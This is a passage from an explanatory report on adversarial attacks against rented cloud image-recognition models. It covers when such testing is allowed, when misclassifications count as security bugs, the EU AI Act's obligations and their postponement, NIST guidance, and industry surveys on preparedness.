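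Cloud providers' rules on security testing mostly concern customers' own servers and networks, and a customer shouldn't assume they also permit attacks on a model it shares with others. Sending a few thousand altered photographs within normal limits resembles ordinary use. Attacks that use large numbers of queries, or tests with explicit pictures, could look like abuse, so it is sensible to get the provider's written agreement first. The customer should never collect illegal images for a test.

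Only some wrong labels count as security flaws. Google's reward criteria for AI bugs, as published in October 2023, included cases where an attacker could reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and gain from it, but excluded wrong answers that could not plausibly lead to harm. By that standard, one bicycle labelled as a motorcycle is an accuracy complaint, while a repeatable way of hiding weapons from a moderation filter is more likely to qualify as a security flaw. A bug report is more useful if it includes the original and altered files, the responses with their times and any version number, and the success rate over many pictures.

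### What the law asks of provider and customer

The EU's AI Act deals with adversarial examples directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include some systems used in recruitment, education, border control and biometric identification. A system that sorts second-hand goods is very unlikely to be classified as high-risk.

The EU has postponed these duties. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the three articles most relevant here.

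Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer can become a provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). An employer that used a general labelling service to rank job applicants by their photographs could therefore become responsible for the robustness of a model it can't inspect or retrain, and would have to rely on test results and the controls around the model. Article 25 also requires a written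 agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers on the information and technical access needed to comply. A standard cloud contract may not include this, so the employer should negotiate it before building the product.

Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for customers who use a high-risk system without becoming its provider. They must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and report serious incidents. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so a marketplace's 90-day retention period for upload records could be too short for such a system.

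Guidance in the United States is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI 100-2 (2025) provides a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning and reviews the defences. For adversarial examples, it highlights adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of a network). Of these, a cloud customer can apply only randomized smoothing without the provider's help.

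### How many organisations prepare for attacks

Surveys suggest that few organisations were well prepared to secure their machine learning systems. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to do so. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become targets, had put more defences in place.

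Both surveys are several years old, and neither focused on companies that rent image recognition. There seems to be no published figure for the share of cloud vision customers who test for adversarial examples. The link between expecting attacks and defending against them is especially concerning for these customers, because a company that mistakes successful attacks for ordinary labelling errors may see no need to start testing.
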